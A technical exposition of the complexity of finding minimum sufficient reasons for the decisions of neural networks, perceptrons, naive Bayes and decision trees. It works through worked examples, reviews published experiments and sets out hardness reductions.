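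The majority vote over 101 features, all equal to 1, shows this without any unproved assumption. A counterexample needs at least 51 zeros, which leaves at most 50 features outside its difference set. A set of 50 features fails to hit the difference set only if it contains exactly the features outside it, so each counterexample rules out at most one set of 50. The algorithm has to rule out all of these sets, about 2 × 10²⁹ of them, before it can try a set of 51.

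In this example, the deletion algorithm needs only 101 checks and always returns a minimum reason. The hitting set algorithm can therefore be impractically slow on a problem that another algorithm solves easily. It works best when changing a few input features can alter the decision, because a small difference set rules out many candidates.

### The original experiments

Ignatiev and colleagues tested both algorithms on 12 standard datasets with 9 to 32 features. For each dataset they trained a network with one hidden layer of 10, 15 or 20 neurons and tried to explain its decision on every sample. They allowed 1,800 seconds per dataset on a laptop.

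With the MILP solver, deletion finished on all 12 datasets and the hitting set algorithm on nine. With the SMT solver, the hitting set algorithm finished on only seven. The number of features does not fully account for the failures. One of the three datasets it did not finish with the MILP solver had only 14 features, while it easily finished one with 22. The table shows per-sample averages for the nine datasets, using the MILP solver.

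| Dataset | Features | Size, subset-minimal | Size, minimum | Seconds, subset-minimal | Seconds, minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| breast-cancer | 9 | 5.15 | 4.86 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| glass | 9 | 7.82 | 7.68 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| glass2 | 9 | 5.20 | 4.51 | 0.15 | 0.74 |
| cleve | 13 | 8.62 | 7.89 | 0.32 | 5.14 |
| cleveland | 13 | 9.23 | 8.92 | 0.34 | 2.03 |
| heart-statlog | 13 | 8.13 | 7.09 | 0.15 | 1.01 |
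| voting | 16 | 4.56 | 3.46 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| hepatitis | 19 | 11.42 | 9.39 | 0.06 | 2.89 |
| spect | 22 | 7.31 | 6.44 | 0.07 | 0.67 |

The minimum reasons had 0.8 fewer features on average. The largest reduction was on the hepatitis dataset, where they had two fewer features but took almost 50 times as long to find.

The paper's summary figures overstate how much smaller minimum reasons were than subset-minimal ones. Subset-minimal reasons used 60.5% of the features on average and minimum reasons 52.6%, but the 60.5% matches the average over all 12 datasets, while the 52.6% covers only the nine that finished. On those nine, subset-minimal reasons used 58.2%, so the gap is 5.6 percentage points instead of 7.9.

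Ignatiev and colleagues concluded that the overall advantage of minimum reasons "seems questionable", given the extra time they take to compute. The reductions in the table support this, since few readers would notice one feature fewer. The times support it less, since the slowest single explanation in the nine datasets took 39 seconds, which is not long for someone who wants to know why a lender refused a loan. The experiment also doesn't show how much shorter minimum reasons would have been on the three unfinished datasets. Two of these had the longest subset-minimal reasons, with about 20 features each, so their reasons could have shrunk the most.

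On images, the exact algorithm did not find a single minimum reason within an hour, whichever solver it used. The networks had 15 or 20 hidden neurons and distinguished two MNIST digits. Deletion took about 53 seconds per image and kept 64% of the pixels on average.

### Later exact results

In *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models*, La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues (2021) looked for the smallest set of words that fixes a network's judgement of whether a text is positive or negative. Their networks had up to six layers and 20,000 parameters, and the texts had up to 100 words. The numbers representing each word outside this set could vary only within a limited range, such as a box around the most similar words. Without such a limit, the smallest reason is often the whole text.

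The plain hitting set algorithm often failed to finish, especially when the range was large. La Malfa and colleagues therefore added a random search for counterexamples that change as few words as possible, which produces small difference sets. They report times for five texts they chose to show the benefit. The plain algorithm reached the two-hour limit on three of them, while the improved version solved these in 79, 159 and 1,521 seconds. On the other two, the time fell from 88 to 9 seconds and from 115 to 10 seconds.

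Another exact method searches directly for the largest set of words that can be left free. It tries adding each word to the free set and abandons a branch when it can no longer lead to a larger set than the best found so far. This method took less than a second on three of the five texts but was about five times slower than the improved hitting set algorithm on the other two.

The best evidence against the 2018 conclusion comes from networks that control a moving agent. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2023) explains whole sequences of actions. In one test, GridWorld, a network with two hidden layers of eight neurons steers an agent across a grid to a target. At each step the network receives eight readings: the positions of the agent and the target, and the outputs of four obstacle sensors. A 14-step run therefore has 112 readings.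 A sufficient reason is a set of these readings, from any of the steps, that guarantees the same actions throughout the run whatever the other readings are.

Bassan, Amir and colleagues look for difference sets one step at a time, starting with those of size 1, rather than joining one copy of the network per step into a single large network and applying the 2018 algorithm. If a change at one step is possible only when earlier readings change too, they work backwards to find which readings. Once they have all the difference sets that contain no smaller one, they compute a single minimum hitting set. The second test system in the table, TurtleBot, is a wheeled robot.

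| | GridWorld | TurtleBot |
|---|---|---|
| Runs solved by the 2018 algorithm | 29.8% | 27.1% |
| Runs solved step by step | 99.7% | 96.8% |
| Average size, subset-minimal | 18 | 6 |
| Average size, minimum | 7 | 5 |
| Average seconds, subset-minimal | 1 | 764 |
| Average seconds, minimum | 39 | 267 |

The sizes and times cover only the runs that finished, and the last four rows refer to the step-by-step methods. On GridWorld, the minimum reasons were less than half as long as the subset-minimal ones. In one eight-step run, five of the 64 readings were enough. On TurtleBot, the minimum reasons were only slightly shorter, but finding one took less time on average than finding a subset-minimal one.

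The large reduction in reason length on GridWorld probably depends on links between the steps. For example, the target does not move, so fixing its position once fixes it for the whole run. The pixels of an image have no such links, so minimum reasons for images may not be shorter by the same factor. Still, the result shows that the small differences in the 2018 table are not typical of all networks.

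These exact results only reach about a hundred features. Recent systems for larger networks, such as those of Bassan and colleagues in 2025 and Elsaleh and colleagues in 2026, are designed to find only subset-minimal reasons. Published minimum reasons for networks with image-sized inputs are hard to find, except for special architectures such as additive networks.

### Bounding the minimum from both sides

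If the exact minimum is too hard to compute, we can still try to show that a reason is not much larger than the minimum. In *Towards Formal XAI*, Bassan and Katz (2022) run two searches in parallel. One uses deletion to find a sufficient reason, whose size is an upper bound on the minimum. The other collects small difference sets to obtain a lower bound.

The second search first frees each feature on its own. If this can change the decision, that feature alone forms a difference set, so every sufficient reason must include it. The search then frees the remaining features two at a time. Every sufficient reason must include at least one feature from each pair that can change the decision. The lower bound is the number of single features found plus the size of a minimum vertex cover of the graph whose edges are these pairs. Each check is usually quick because almost all the features are fixed,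 but an image with 784 pixels can require about 307,000 checks for the pairs alone.

For the applicant 1111, no single change leads to a refusal. The only pairs of changes that do are {1,2}, {1,3} and {1,4}. Feature 1 is in all three, so the lower bound is 1. If deletion returned {2,3,4}, we would know that this reason is at most three times as long as the minimum. If it returned {1}, the upper and lower bounds would both be 1, which would prove that {1} is minimum.

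A large ratio between the bounds does not show that a shorter reason exists. For the refusal at 0000, changing feature 1 alone can change the decision, but changing any two of the other features cannot, so the lower bound is 1. Deletion always finds a reason with two features, so the ratio is 2 even though the reason is already minimum. We would need the difference set {2,3,4} to prove that this reason is minimum, and for an image, checking every set of three pixels would take far longer than checking every pair.

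Bassan and Katz tested this on networks with hidden layers of 30 and 10 neurons, using MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images. After at most an hour per image, the reasons for MNIST were on average no more than 1.61 times as long as the minimum. The corresponding figure for Fashion-MNIST is 1.19 in the paper's text and 1.23 in a table. All the Fashion-MNIST runs finished within the hour, but only 16% of the MNIST runs did. The others stopped before every pixel had been tested for deletion, so some of the MNIST gap may come from pixels that could still have been removed.

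The choice of images probably helped. Bassan and Katz used the 100 images from each collection on which the network was least confident. They note that such images tend to have longer reasons. These images are also likely to have more pixels that can individually change the decision, which raises the lower bound.

The lower bound may also be miscalculated. Bassan and Katz approximated the minimum vertex cover with a greedy algorithm that repeatedly picks an uncovered pair and takes both of its features. The resulting cover can be up to twice as large as necessary, so its size must be halved to give a valid lower bound. For the applicant 1111, the algorithm might pick {1,2} and stop with a cover of size 2, although the minimum reason has only one feature. Bassan and Katz don't mention halving. If they used the full size, the reported ratios are too low, and the correct ones could be up to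 twice as high.

Dividing each image into groups of neighbouring pixels, and fixing or freeing each group as a whole, reduced the average time for MNIST from 3,265 seconds to 115, and every run finished. But a group has to stay fixed even if only one of its pixels matters, so the ratio measured against the smallest reason made of single pixels rose from 1.61 to 5.13.

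## Linear models, where sorting the features is enough

In an MLP, how much it helps to fix one feature can depend on which others are fixed, which makes minimum reasons hard to find. A perceptron has no hidden layer, so this dependence does not arise. Barceló and colleagues proved that sorting a perceptron's features once is enough to find a minimum reason. The same year, Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues published the same result for a slightly larger class of classifiers in *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay* (2020).

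### The worst completion

A perceptron with weights w₁, …, wₙ and bias b returns 1 when w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b ≥ 0. Suppose it returns 1 on the input x and we fix the features in a set S. Each free feature lowers the sum as far as it can by taking the value 0 if its weight is positive and 1 if its weight is negative. Its contribution is then min(0, wᵢ), so the lowest sum of any completion is

W(S) = b + (sum of wᵢxᵢ for i in S) + (sum of min(0, wᵢ) for i not in S).

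S is a sufficient reason exactly when W(S) ≥ 0. We can compute W(S) in one pass through the weights, so the sufficiency check takes linear time.

Ranges computed for MLPs can be too wide, but W(S) is exact, because the free features can all take their worst values at once.

For the input 1101, a linear model with weights (4, 3, −2, 1) and bias −3 has the sum 4 + 3 + 1 − 3 = 5, so it outputs 1. The set {2,4} is not sufficient, because the completion 0111 has the sum W({2,4}) = −3 + 3 + 1 − 2 = −1. The set {2,3} is barely sufficient, because W({2,3}) = −3 + 3 + 0 = 0.

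### Sorting by score

The score sᵢ of a feature is wᵢ if the feature is 1 and −wᵢ if it is 0. Flipping the feature would lower the sum by sᵢ, so the score measures how strongly the feature's current value supports the decision. In the example, the scores are 4, 3, 2 and 1. Feature 3 has a positive score because its weight is negative and its value is 0.

The algorithm has three steps:

1. Sort the features from the highest score to the lowest.
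2. Starting with no features fixed, fix them in this order until the worst-case sum is at least 0.
3. Return the fixed features.

| Fixed features | Worst completion | Worst-case sum |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0010 | −5 |
| {1} | 1010 | −1 |
| {1,2} | 1110 | 2 |

The minimum size is therefore 2. Most of the work is in the sorting, which takes on the order of n log n comparisons.

If feature 3 were 1 instead of 0, the perceptron would still return 1, but the feature's score would be −2. The feature would already have its worst value, so fixing it would not raise the worst-case sum, and a subset-minimal reason never contains a feature like this.

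### Why no smaller set is sufficient

When we fix feature i, its term in W changes from min(0, wᵢ) to wᵢxᵢ. There are two cases:

- If xᵢ = 1, the sum rises by wᵢ when the weight is positive and does not change when it is negative.
- If xᵢ = 0, the sum rises by −wᵢ when the weight is negative and does not change when it is positive.

In both cases the gain is max(0, sᵢ), whatever else is fixed. The worst-case sum is therefore

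W(S) = W(∅) + (sum of max(0, sᵢ) for i in S).

Suppose a set R of k features is a sufficient reason, and let T be the k features with the highest scores. If R and T differ, we can replace a feature that is only in R with one that is only in T. The new feature has at least as high a score, so the worst-case sum does not fall and the set remains sufficient. Repeating this turns R into T, so T is also sufficient. Therefore, the first set that passes in step 2 is a minimum reason.

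The deletion algorithm also finds a minimum reason if it tries to delete the lowest-scoring features first. For MLPs, there is almost certainly no equally efficient rule for choosing the order.

The majority vote over 101 features is also a perceptron, and the hitting set algorithm is impractically slow on it. When every feature is 1, all the scores are equal and the sorting algorithm stops after fixing any 51 features.

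A minimum reason that is easy to find can still be long. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel, 2025) gives an example with 1,000 features, all equal to 1. The first has weight 1,000, the others have weight 1, and the weighted sum must reach 1,250. Every minimum reason consists of the first feature and 250 others.

The method also depends on counting every feature equally. Marques-Silva and colleagues point out that the task is a special case of the knapsack problem, in which we choose items with different values and penalties. Here a feature's value is its gain, the chosen features must reach a given total value, and every feature has a penalty of 1. If the penalties differ, for example because some features are harder for an applicant to understand, finding the sufficient reason with the lowest total penalty is NP-hard in general. Suppose feature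 1 in our example has a penalty of 10 and the others have a penalty of 1. Sorting by score gives {1,2}, which has a total penalty of 11, but {2,3} is also sufficient and has a total penalty of only 2.

### Refusals, numerical features and naive Bayes

When the perceptron returns 0, we need the highest possible sum to stay below 0, so the signs of the scores are reversed. Subercaseaux and colleagues cover both outputs with one formula:

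sᵢ = wᵢ(2xᵢ − 1)(2f(x) − 1).

The perceptron for the loan rule computes the sum 3x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − 3, and the feature scores for the refusal at 0000 are 3, 1, 1 and 1. With no features fixed, the highest possible sum is 3. Fixing feature 1 lowers it to 0, which still gives approval, and fixing one more feature lowers it to −1. The minimum size is therefore 2.

For features with more than two values, only the formula for the gain changes. For a decision with output 1, the gain is the feature's present contribution to the sum minus its lowest possible contribution. If income ranges from 0 to 1 and has weight 5, fixing it at 0.8 gains 4, and fixing it at 0.2 gains 1. Two applicants can therefore have different minimum reasons even if the same features count in their favor. A reason that fixes income at 0.8 also holds for any higher income because the weight is positive, so its condition can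 be "income of at least 0.8".

Sorting also works when the contributions are nonlinear, as long as the model adds them up and we can find the lowest value of each. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025) prove in *Additive Models Explained* that if each feature has a constant number of possible values, finding a minimum reason takes polynomial time even when each feature first goes through its own neural network.

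The algorithm also works for naive Bayes classifiers. These are the simplest Bayesian network classifiers, the family for which Shih and colleagues introduced PI-explanations. A naive Bayes classifier treats the features as independent within each class. For each class, it multiplies the probability of the class by the probability of each feature value given that class, and it chooses the class with the larger product. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums.

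In an example from Marques-Silva and colleagues, such a classifier predicts whether a listener is young or old from which of four radio stations they like. For a listener who likes stations 1 and 3 but not 2 and 4, it predicts "young".

| | Probability if young | Probability if old | Gain from fixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class | 0.10 | 0.90 | |
| Likes station 1 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 6.4 |
| Does not like station 2 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 5.9 |
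| Likes station 3 | 0.02 | 0.34 | 0 |
| Does not like station 4 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 2.5 |

Liking station 3 already counts against "young", so fixing it doesn't help. Fixing the first two features is just enough. In the worst completion, the listener also likes station 4, and the products are about 0.00036 for "young" and 0.00034 for "old".

### Listing every subset-minimal reason

The loan applicant whose guarantor may withdraw needs a reason other than the shortest one. For linear classifiers, Marques-Silva and colleagues showed how to list all the subset-minimal reasons with polynomial delay, so the wait for each new reason is at most polynomial in the size of the input. Producing the whole list can still take exponential time, as it does for the majority vote.

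Their algorithm takes the features in decreasing order of gain and decides whether to fix or free each one. In the example with scores 4, 3, 2 and 1, the worst-case sum starts at −5, so the fixed features must have a total gain of at least 5. The search outputs a reason as soon as it reaches this total, and abandons a branch if fixing all the remaining features would still leave the total below 5.

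| Choices | Total gain | Highest total still possible | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| fix 1 and 2 | 7 | | report {1,2} |
| fix 1, free 2, fix 3 | 6 | | report {1,3} |
| fix 1, free 2 and 3, fix 4 | 5 | | report {1,4} |
| fix 1, free 2, 3 and 4 | 4 | 4 | abandon |
| free 1, fix 2 and 3 | 5 | | report {2,3} |
| free 1, fix 2, free 3 | 3 | 4 | abandon |
| free 1 and 2 | 0 | 3 | abandon |

Every reported set is subset-minimal. The last feature fixed has the smallest gain in the set, and the total was too low without it, so removing any other feature would also leave the total too low. The search also finds every subset-minimal reason, since it never reaches the required total before fixing all of that reason's features.

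After the initial sorting, the number of steps between consecutive reports grows only linearly with the number of features, because the search never goes far into a branch that contains no reason. The first set reported is always a minimum reason, because the search starts by fixing the features with the largest gains.

Marques-Silva and colleagues tested the algorithm on naive Bayes classifiers for 37 datasets, listing up to a million reasons for each of 94,174 inputs. The average time per input was 0.23 seconds, and the longest was under 12 seconds. The earlier method by Shih and colleagues could convert only nine of the 37 classifiers into decision diagrams, running out of memory on 19 and out of time on nine. For this comparison, Marques-Silva and colleagues had to recode all features as yes/no and retrain the classifiers, which they acknowledge was not ideal. Even excluding conversion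 time, the earlier method was 4 to 20 times slower on the classifiers it could convert.

They also used complete lists to evaluate two heuristic explanation methods, Anchor and SHAP, counting a feature as important if it appeared in many subset-minimal reasons. Both methods usually picked some of these features, but Anchor picked none of them in more than 2,000 cases. This is weak evidence against Anchor, because a feature's frequency can be a poor measure of its importance. For example, the approval at 1111 has two subset-minimal reasons, {1} and {2,3,4}. Each feature appears in one of them, although the guarantor alone is enough for approval and savings alone are not.

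### What one hidden unit changes

Sorting works because the gain from fixing a feature does not depend on the other fixed features. The MLP for the loan rule lacks this property. Its output depends on the sum x₁ + relu(x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − 2) − 1, and at 1111 the gain from fixing feature 2 varies:

| Features already fixed | Worst-case sum before | Worst-case sum after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | −1 | −1 | 0 |
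| {3} | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| {3,4} | −1 | 0 | 1 |

No single score can describe feature 2 in this network. We can avoid this here by using the perceptron with the same outputs, where fixing feature 2 always gains 1.

A small change to the rule makes this impossible. Suppose a guarantor counts only if she has collateral, which we add as feature 5. The rule is now

(x₁ AND x₅) OR (x₂ AND x₃ AND x₄),

and a network with one hidden unit can compute it:

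u = relu(x₁ + x₅ − 1), output = step(3u + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − 3).

For an applicant who meets all five conditions, the worst-case sum with no features fixed is −3. Fixing each of features 2, 3 and 4 raises the sum by 1. Fixing feature 1 or 5 alone doesn't raise it, but fixing both raises it by 3. Sorting features by their individual gains therefore gives {2,3,4}, while the minimum reason is {1,5}.

No perceptron computes this rule. It would have to approve an applicant who meets only conditions 1 and 5, and another who meets only 2, 3 and 4. It would have to refuse one who meets only 1, 2 and 3, and another who meets only 4 and 5. Exactly one applicant in each pair meets each condition, so the two applicants' sums add up to the same total in both pairs. But this total would have to be at least 0 for the approved pair and below 0 for the refused pair.

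One hidden unit can even make the sufficiency check intractable. The subset sum problem, which is NP-complete, asks whether some of the given whole numbers a₁, …, aₙ add up to a target t. Let z = a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ − t, and consider the network

u = relu(z), output = step(2u − z − 1).

Since 2u − z is the absolute value of z, the network returns 0 only when z = 0, that is, when the chosen numbers add up to t. The empty set is therefore sufficient for an output of 1 exactly when no choice of numbers adds up to t. With the numbers 3, 5 and 6, the empty set is sufficient for t = 7 but not for t = 8, because 3 + 5 = 8.

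This does not contradict Sälzer and Lange's result that verification takes polynomial time when the number of ReLU units is bounded. Their result is for real-valued features, which can take fractional values and so reach any target between 0 and the total of the numbers.

*What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) shows the same sudden increase in complexity when perceptrons vote on a decision. Checking sufficiency is already coNP-complete for two perceptrons, which the paper proves using subset sum. With five perceptrons, finding a minimum reason is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, as it is for MLPs.

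With only two perceptrons, the check is hard only when the weights have many digits, whereas for MLPs in general it is hard even with small weights. If the weights are small whole numbers, we can go through the free features one at a time and record every pair of sums that the two perceptrons can reach. The number of pairs is polynomial, so the check takes polynomial time.

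## Decision trees, where checking is easy and searching is hard

Sorting works for a perceptron because fixing a given feature always gains the same amount, whichever other features are fixed. In a decision tree, the effect of one feature depends on the others, so features can't be sorted by a fixed score. Checking sufficiency is still as fast as it is for perceptrons, because a tree lists every route to a decision explicitly. But Barceló and colleagues proved that finding a minimum sufficient reason is NP-complete.

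### Cutting the branches that contradict the reason

A decision tree starts at the root, which tests one feature. Each answer leads to another test or to a leaf, which gives the output. We can assume that no path tests the same feature twice, because we could remove the second test without changing the output. Here is a tree for the loan rule x₁ OR (x₂ AND x₃ AND x₄).

| Test | If 1 | If 0 |
|---|---|---|
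| x₁ (root) | approve | test x₂ |
| x₂ | test x₃ | refuse |
| x₃ | test x₄ | refuse |
| x₄ | approve | refuse |

To check whether a set S of features is a sufficient reason for an input x, we cut the branch that x does not take at every node that tests a feature in S. S is sufficient exactly when all the leaves still connected to the root give the same output.

To check {2,3} at 1111, we cut the 0-branches at x₂ and x₃. Three leaves remain, and one is a refusal, so the set is not sufficient. The path to this leaf has x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1, x₃ = 1 and x₄ = 0, which is the earlier counterexample 0110. To check {1}, we cut the 0-branch at the root. The only remaining leaf is an approval, so {1} is sufficient.

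This check is exact. Every completion of S ends at a remaining leaf, and each remaining leaf has a completion that reaches it, because the path to the leaf tests each free feature at most once and we can give the feature whatever value the path requires. The check takes one pass through the tree, so it runs in linear time. It also works for free binary decision diagrams, which generalize decision trees by letting different branches lead to the same node.

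An MLP with N ReLU units can have up to 2ᴺ combinations of active and inactive units to consider. In a tree, each case has its own leaf, so going through all the cases takes time proportional to the size of the tree.

Because the check is fast, the deletion algorithm finds a subset-minimal reason in polynomial time. It can start from the features on the path that x follows, rather than all n features. The path features are a sufficient reason because they lead every completion to the same leaf, but some of them may be unnecessary. At 0111, the path tests all four features, but {2,3,4} is enough. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, study this redundancy in theory and in practice.

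Starting from the path can also exclude some reasons. At 1111 the path tests only x₁, so deletion cannot return {2,3,4}.

### Every opposing leaf gives a difference set

An opposing leaf is one whose output differs from f(x). Its difference set contains the features whose values on the path to the leaf differ from their values in x. If S contains one of these features, fixing it to its value in x blocks the path at that feature's test. Otherwise, some input that agrees with x on S still reaches the leaf. So S is a sufficient reason exactly when it shares a feature with the difference set of every opposing leaf.

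The loan tree has three opposing leaves at 1111, with the difference sets {1,2}, {1,3} and {1,4}. Both {1} and {2,3,4} hit all three.

For a neural network, the hitting set algorithm has to find the difference sets one counterexample at a time. A decision tree has at most one difference set per leaf, and we can collect them all in one pass. Finding a minimum reason for a tree is therefore a hitting set problem of modest size, which we can give to a MaxSAT solver in one call.

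This also shows that the problem is in NP, since we can quickly check whether a given set of at most k features is sufficient. It does not show that the problem is NP-hard, because finding a minimum hitting set is hard for arbitrary collections of sets, but the sets that come from a tree might have structure that makes it easier.

### Turning a graph into a tree

Barceló and colleagues prove NP-hardness with a reduction from a problem about directed graphs, which consist of vertices and arrows between them. A graph is acyclic if no route along the arrows returns to its starting point. A set D of vertices is dominating if every vertex outside D has an incoming arrow from a vertex in D. Deciding whether an acyclic graph has a dominating set of at most k vertices is NP-complete.

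In the graph 1 → 2 → 3 → 4, for example, {1,3} is dominating because vertex 1 has an arrow to 2 and vertex 3 has an arrow to 4. The set {1,2,4} is dominating too. Every dominating set must contain vertex 1, which has no incoming arrow.

The reduction uses one feature per vertex and builds the tree as follows:

1. Number the vertices so that every arrow goes from a lower number to a higher one. This is possible because the graph is acyclic.
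2. Build a spine of tests for the features n, n − 1, …, 1, in that order. As long as the answer is 1, continue along the spine. If every answer is 1, output 1.
3. If feature i is 0, leave the spine and test the vertices that have an arrow to i, one after another. Output 1 as soon as one of them is 1. If all of them are 0, or if there are none, output 0.
4. Ask whether the input with every feature equal to 1 has a sufficient reason with at most k features.

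For the graph 1 → 2 → 3 → 4, this gives a tree with seven tests and eight leaves.

| Test on the spine | If 1 | If 0 |
|---|---|---|
| x₄ (root) | continue to x₃ | test x₃ and output its value |
| x₃ | continue to x₂ | test x₂ and output its value |
| x₂ | continue to x₁ | test x₁ and output its value |
| x₁ | output 1 | output 0 |

To check {1,3} at 1111, we cut the 0-branches at every test of x₁ and x₃, including those off the spine. A completion can then leave the spine only at x₄ or x₂. If it leaves at x₄, the next test is x₃, which is fixed at 1. If it leaves at x₂, the next test is x₁, which is also fixed at 1. All the remaining leaves output 1, so {1,3} is sufficient.

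With {1,2,4} fixed, a completion can leave the spine only at x₃. The next test is x₂, which is fixed at 1, so this set is sufficient too. None of its features can go:

| Feature removed | Set left | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | {2,4} | 0111 |
| 2 | {1,4} | 1001 |
| 4 | {1,2} | 1100 |

So {1,2,4} is subset-minimal but has one more feature than {1,3}. Every sufficient reason needs feature 1 to exclude 0111, and {1} alone fails on 1100, so no single feature is sufficient and {1,3} is a minimum reason. The deletion algorithm returns {1,2,4} if it tries deleting feature 3 before features 2 and 4, which happens in eight of the 24 orders.

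The difference sets show why the reduction works for every acyclic graph. The tree has one opposing leaf for each vertex i. On the path to this leaf, the features numbered above i are 1, while the features for i and for every vertex with an arrow to i are 0. The difference set therefore consists of i and those vertices. A set S is a sufficient reason exactly when it hits every difference set, which means that for every i, S contains i or a vertex with an arrow to i. This is the definition of a dominating set, so the sufficient reasons are exactly the dominating sets.

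Barceló and colleagues use completions instead. If S does not dominate vertex i, they set all features numbered above i to 1 and all other free features to 0. The path then leaves the spine at i, every feature tested after that is 0, and the path ends at a leaf with output 0, so S is not sufficient.

On any one input, the tree checks only the vertex for the highest-numbered feature that is 0. On 0101, for example, it leaves the spine at x₃, tests x₂, which is 1, and outputs 1 without checking vertex 1. But {2,4} is not a sufficient reason, because another completion, 0111, reaches the test of x₁ and gets the output 0. Since a sufficient reason must hold for all completions, each path can check a different vertex. This keeps the tree small, with one test for each vertex and one for each arrow.

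The reduction would fail for a graph with a cycle, such as 1 → 2 → 3 → 1. A completion that leaves the spine at x₁ would next reach a test of x₃, but the path already requires x₃ to be 1. The leaf with output 0 would be unreachable, so {2} would be a sufficient reason even though a dominating set of this graph needs two vertices.

*Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations* (2021) gives another proof, by reduction from minimum vertex cover, that also uses the all-ones input. The tree tests one vertex of an undirected graph at a time. If the vertex is 0, the tree outputs 1 only if all its neighbours are 1. If the vertex is 1, the tree removes it from the graph and continues with the rest. Each opposing leaf corresponds to an edge, and its difference set is the two ends of that edge. So the problem is NP-hard even when there are only two ways to exclude each opposing leaf.

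### What has to be small for the search to be fast

NP-completeness leaves open whether the problem becomes easy when some part of it is small. Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025) examine this in *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, an extended version of their 2024 paper with the same title. They look for algorithms whose running time is some function of a chosen parameter multiplied by a power of the input size that does not depend on the parameter. The function may grow very fast. A problem with such an algorithm is called fixed-parameter tractable.

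An obvious parameter is k, the size of the reason. Each check is fast, so trying every set of at most k features takes polynomial time for any fixed k, but the degree of the polynomial grows with k.

Ordyniak and colleagues show that we probably can't avoid this growth. They prove that the problem is W[2]-hard when k is the parameter, so it is fixed-parameter tractable only if a large family of other problems is too, which most researchers doubt. A summary table in the paper lists only the weaker W[1]-hardness, but the theorem states W[2]-hardness.

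The proof reduces the hitting set problem directly to trees. Given a collection of sets, it builds a tree that outputs 1 exactly when the features equal to 1 form one of the sets. For the sets {1,2} and {2,3}, the tree outputs 1 only on 110 and 011. At 000 the output is 0, and a sufficient reason has to exclude both of those inputs, so it needs a feature from each set. Feature 2 is enough because it belongs to both. The number of tests is at most the number of sets times the number of features, so the tree is never too large to build. Any collection of nonempty sets can therefore arise from a tree, including collections for which the hitting set problem is hard.

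The proof works even if every path must test the features in the same order. Ordyniak and colleagues found this surprising because these trees are a much more restricted class.

The link with hitting sets also determines how well we can approximate a minimum reason. The standard greedy algorithm repeatedly fixes the feature that excludes the most opposing leaves still remaining. With m opposing leaves, its reason is at most about ln m + 1 times as long as the minimum, or about eight times for 1,000 leaves. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a much better factor for hitting sets, and by the reduction the same holds for trees. Deletion has no comparable guarantee. It can do as badly as possible on the loan rule with a longer AND, even though that rule still has a small tree.

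A more useful parameter is the number of leaves in the rarer class (the output that fewer leaves give). Ordyniak and colleagues prove that the problem is fixed-parameter tractable in this number, and therefore also in the size of the tree. They derive this from a general theorem about logic circuits, but a simpler argument works for a single tree.

Suppose a bank's tree has ten leaves that output "fraud" and thousands that output "legitimate". A "legitimate" decision then has only ten opposing leaves. We go through the features one at a time and record, for each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sets of opposing leaves, the fewest features that exclude every leaf in the set. This takes about 1,024 steps per feature.

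If the decision is "fraud", there are thousands of opposing leaves, but once we fix the features in a sufficient reason, only "fraud" leaves can be reached from the root. We can try all 1,024 sets of these leaves. For each set, we keep only the paths from the root to the chosen leaves. If a test has one branch left, its feature must be fixed, and if it has two, its feature must be free. We discard the set if a feature would have to be both fixed and free, or if a fixed feature would need a different value than it has in x.

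The approval at 1111 shows how this works. The loan tree has two approving leaves, one directly below x₁ and one below x₄.

| Approving leaves kept | Features to fix | Result |
|---|---|---|
| below x₁ | 1 | {1} |
| below x₄ | 1, 2, 3, 4 | discard, since the path needs x₁ = 0 |
| both | 2, 3, 4 | {2,3,4} |

A reason can also be easy to find when each opposing leaf has a small difference set. If each set has at most d features, we pick an opposing leaf that is still reachable from the root and try fixing each feature in its difference set, then repeat the process for each choice. At least one feature from each set must be in the reason, so after k rounds we have tried at most dᵏ combinations. For the trees in the vertex cover proof, d is 2, so a search for a reason with at most ten features tries at most 1,024 combinations, no matter how many features the tree tests.

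All of this applies to a single tree. Random forests, which classify by a vote of many trees, are harder to explain because each completion takes a path through every tree. We can combine a fixed number of trees into one by attaching a copy of the second tree to every leaf of the first, then repeating this for each remaining tree. Three trees with 100 leaves each give a tree with at most a million leaves, but the size grows exponentially with the number of trees. Ordyniak and colleagues prove that finding even a subset-minimal reason for a majority vote of trees is coNP-hard in general, even if no tree has more than two tests.

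### Perceptrons, trees and networks compared

The results for the three main types of classifier are as follows.

| Task | Perceptron | Decision tree | MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency check | linear time | linear time | coNP-complete |
| Finding a subset-minimal reason | polynomial time | polynomial time | coNP-hard, but polynomial time with an NP oracle |
| Finding a minimum reason | polynomial time | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

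The first and last rows come from Barceló and colleagues, who left subset-minimal reasons out of their paper for lack of space. For perceptrons and trees, the middle row follows from the fast check and the deletion algorithm. For MLPs, hardness follows from the reduction from tautologies, and Ordyniak and colleagues extend the idea behind it to any type of model.

Finding a minimum reason has two parts, the check and the search over sets, and either can be hard.

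In a perceptron, neither part is hard. We can compute the worst completion directly, and sorting the scores tells us which features to fix.

In a decision tree, cutting branches is enough to check whether a set of features is sufficient, but finding a smallest sufficient set remains hard because the usefulness of fixing one feature depends on which others are fixed. In the graph example, feature 4 is necessary in {1,2,4} but would add nothing to {1,3}.

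In an MLP, both parts are hard.

Finding a minimum reason for an MLP is the only task in the table that would not take polynomial time with an NP oracle, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses.

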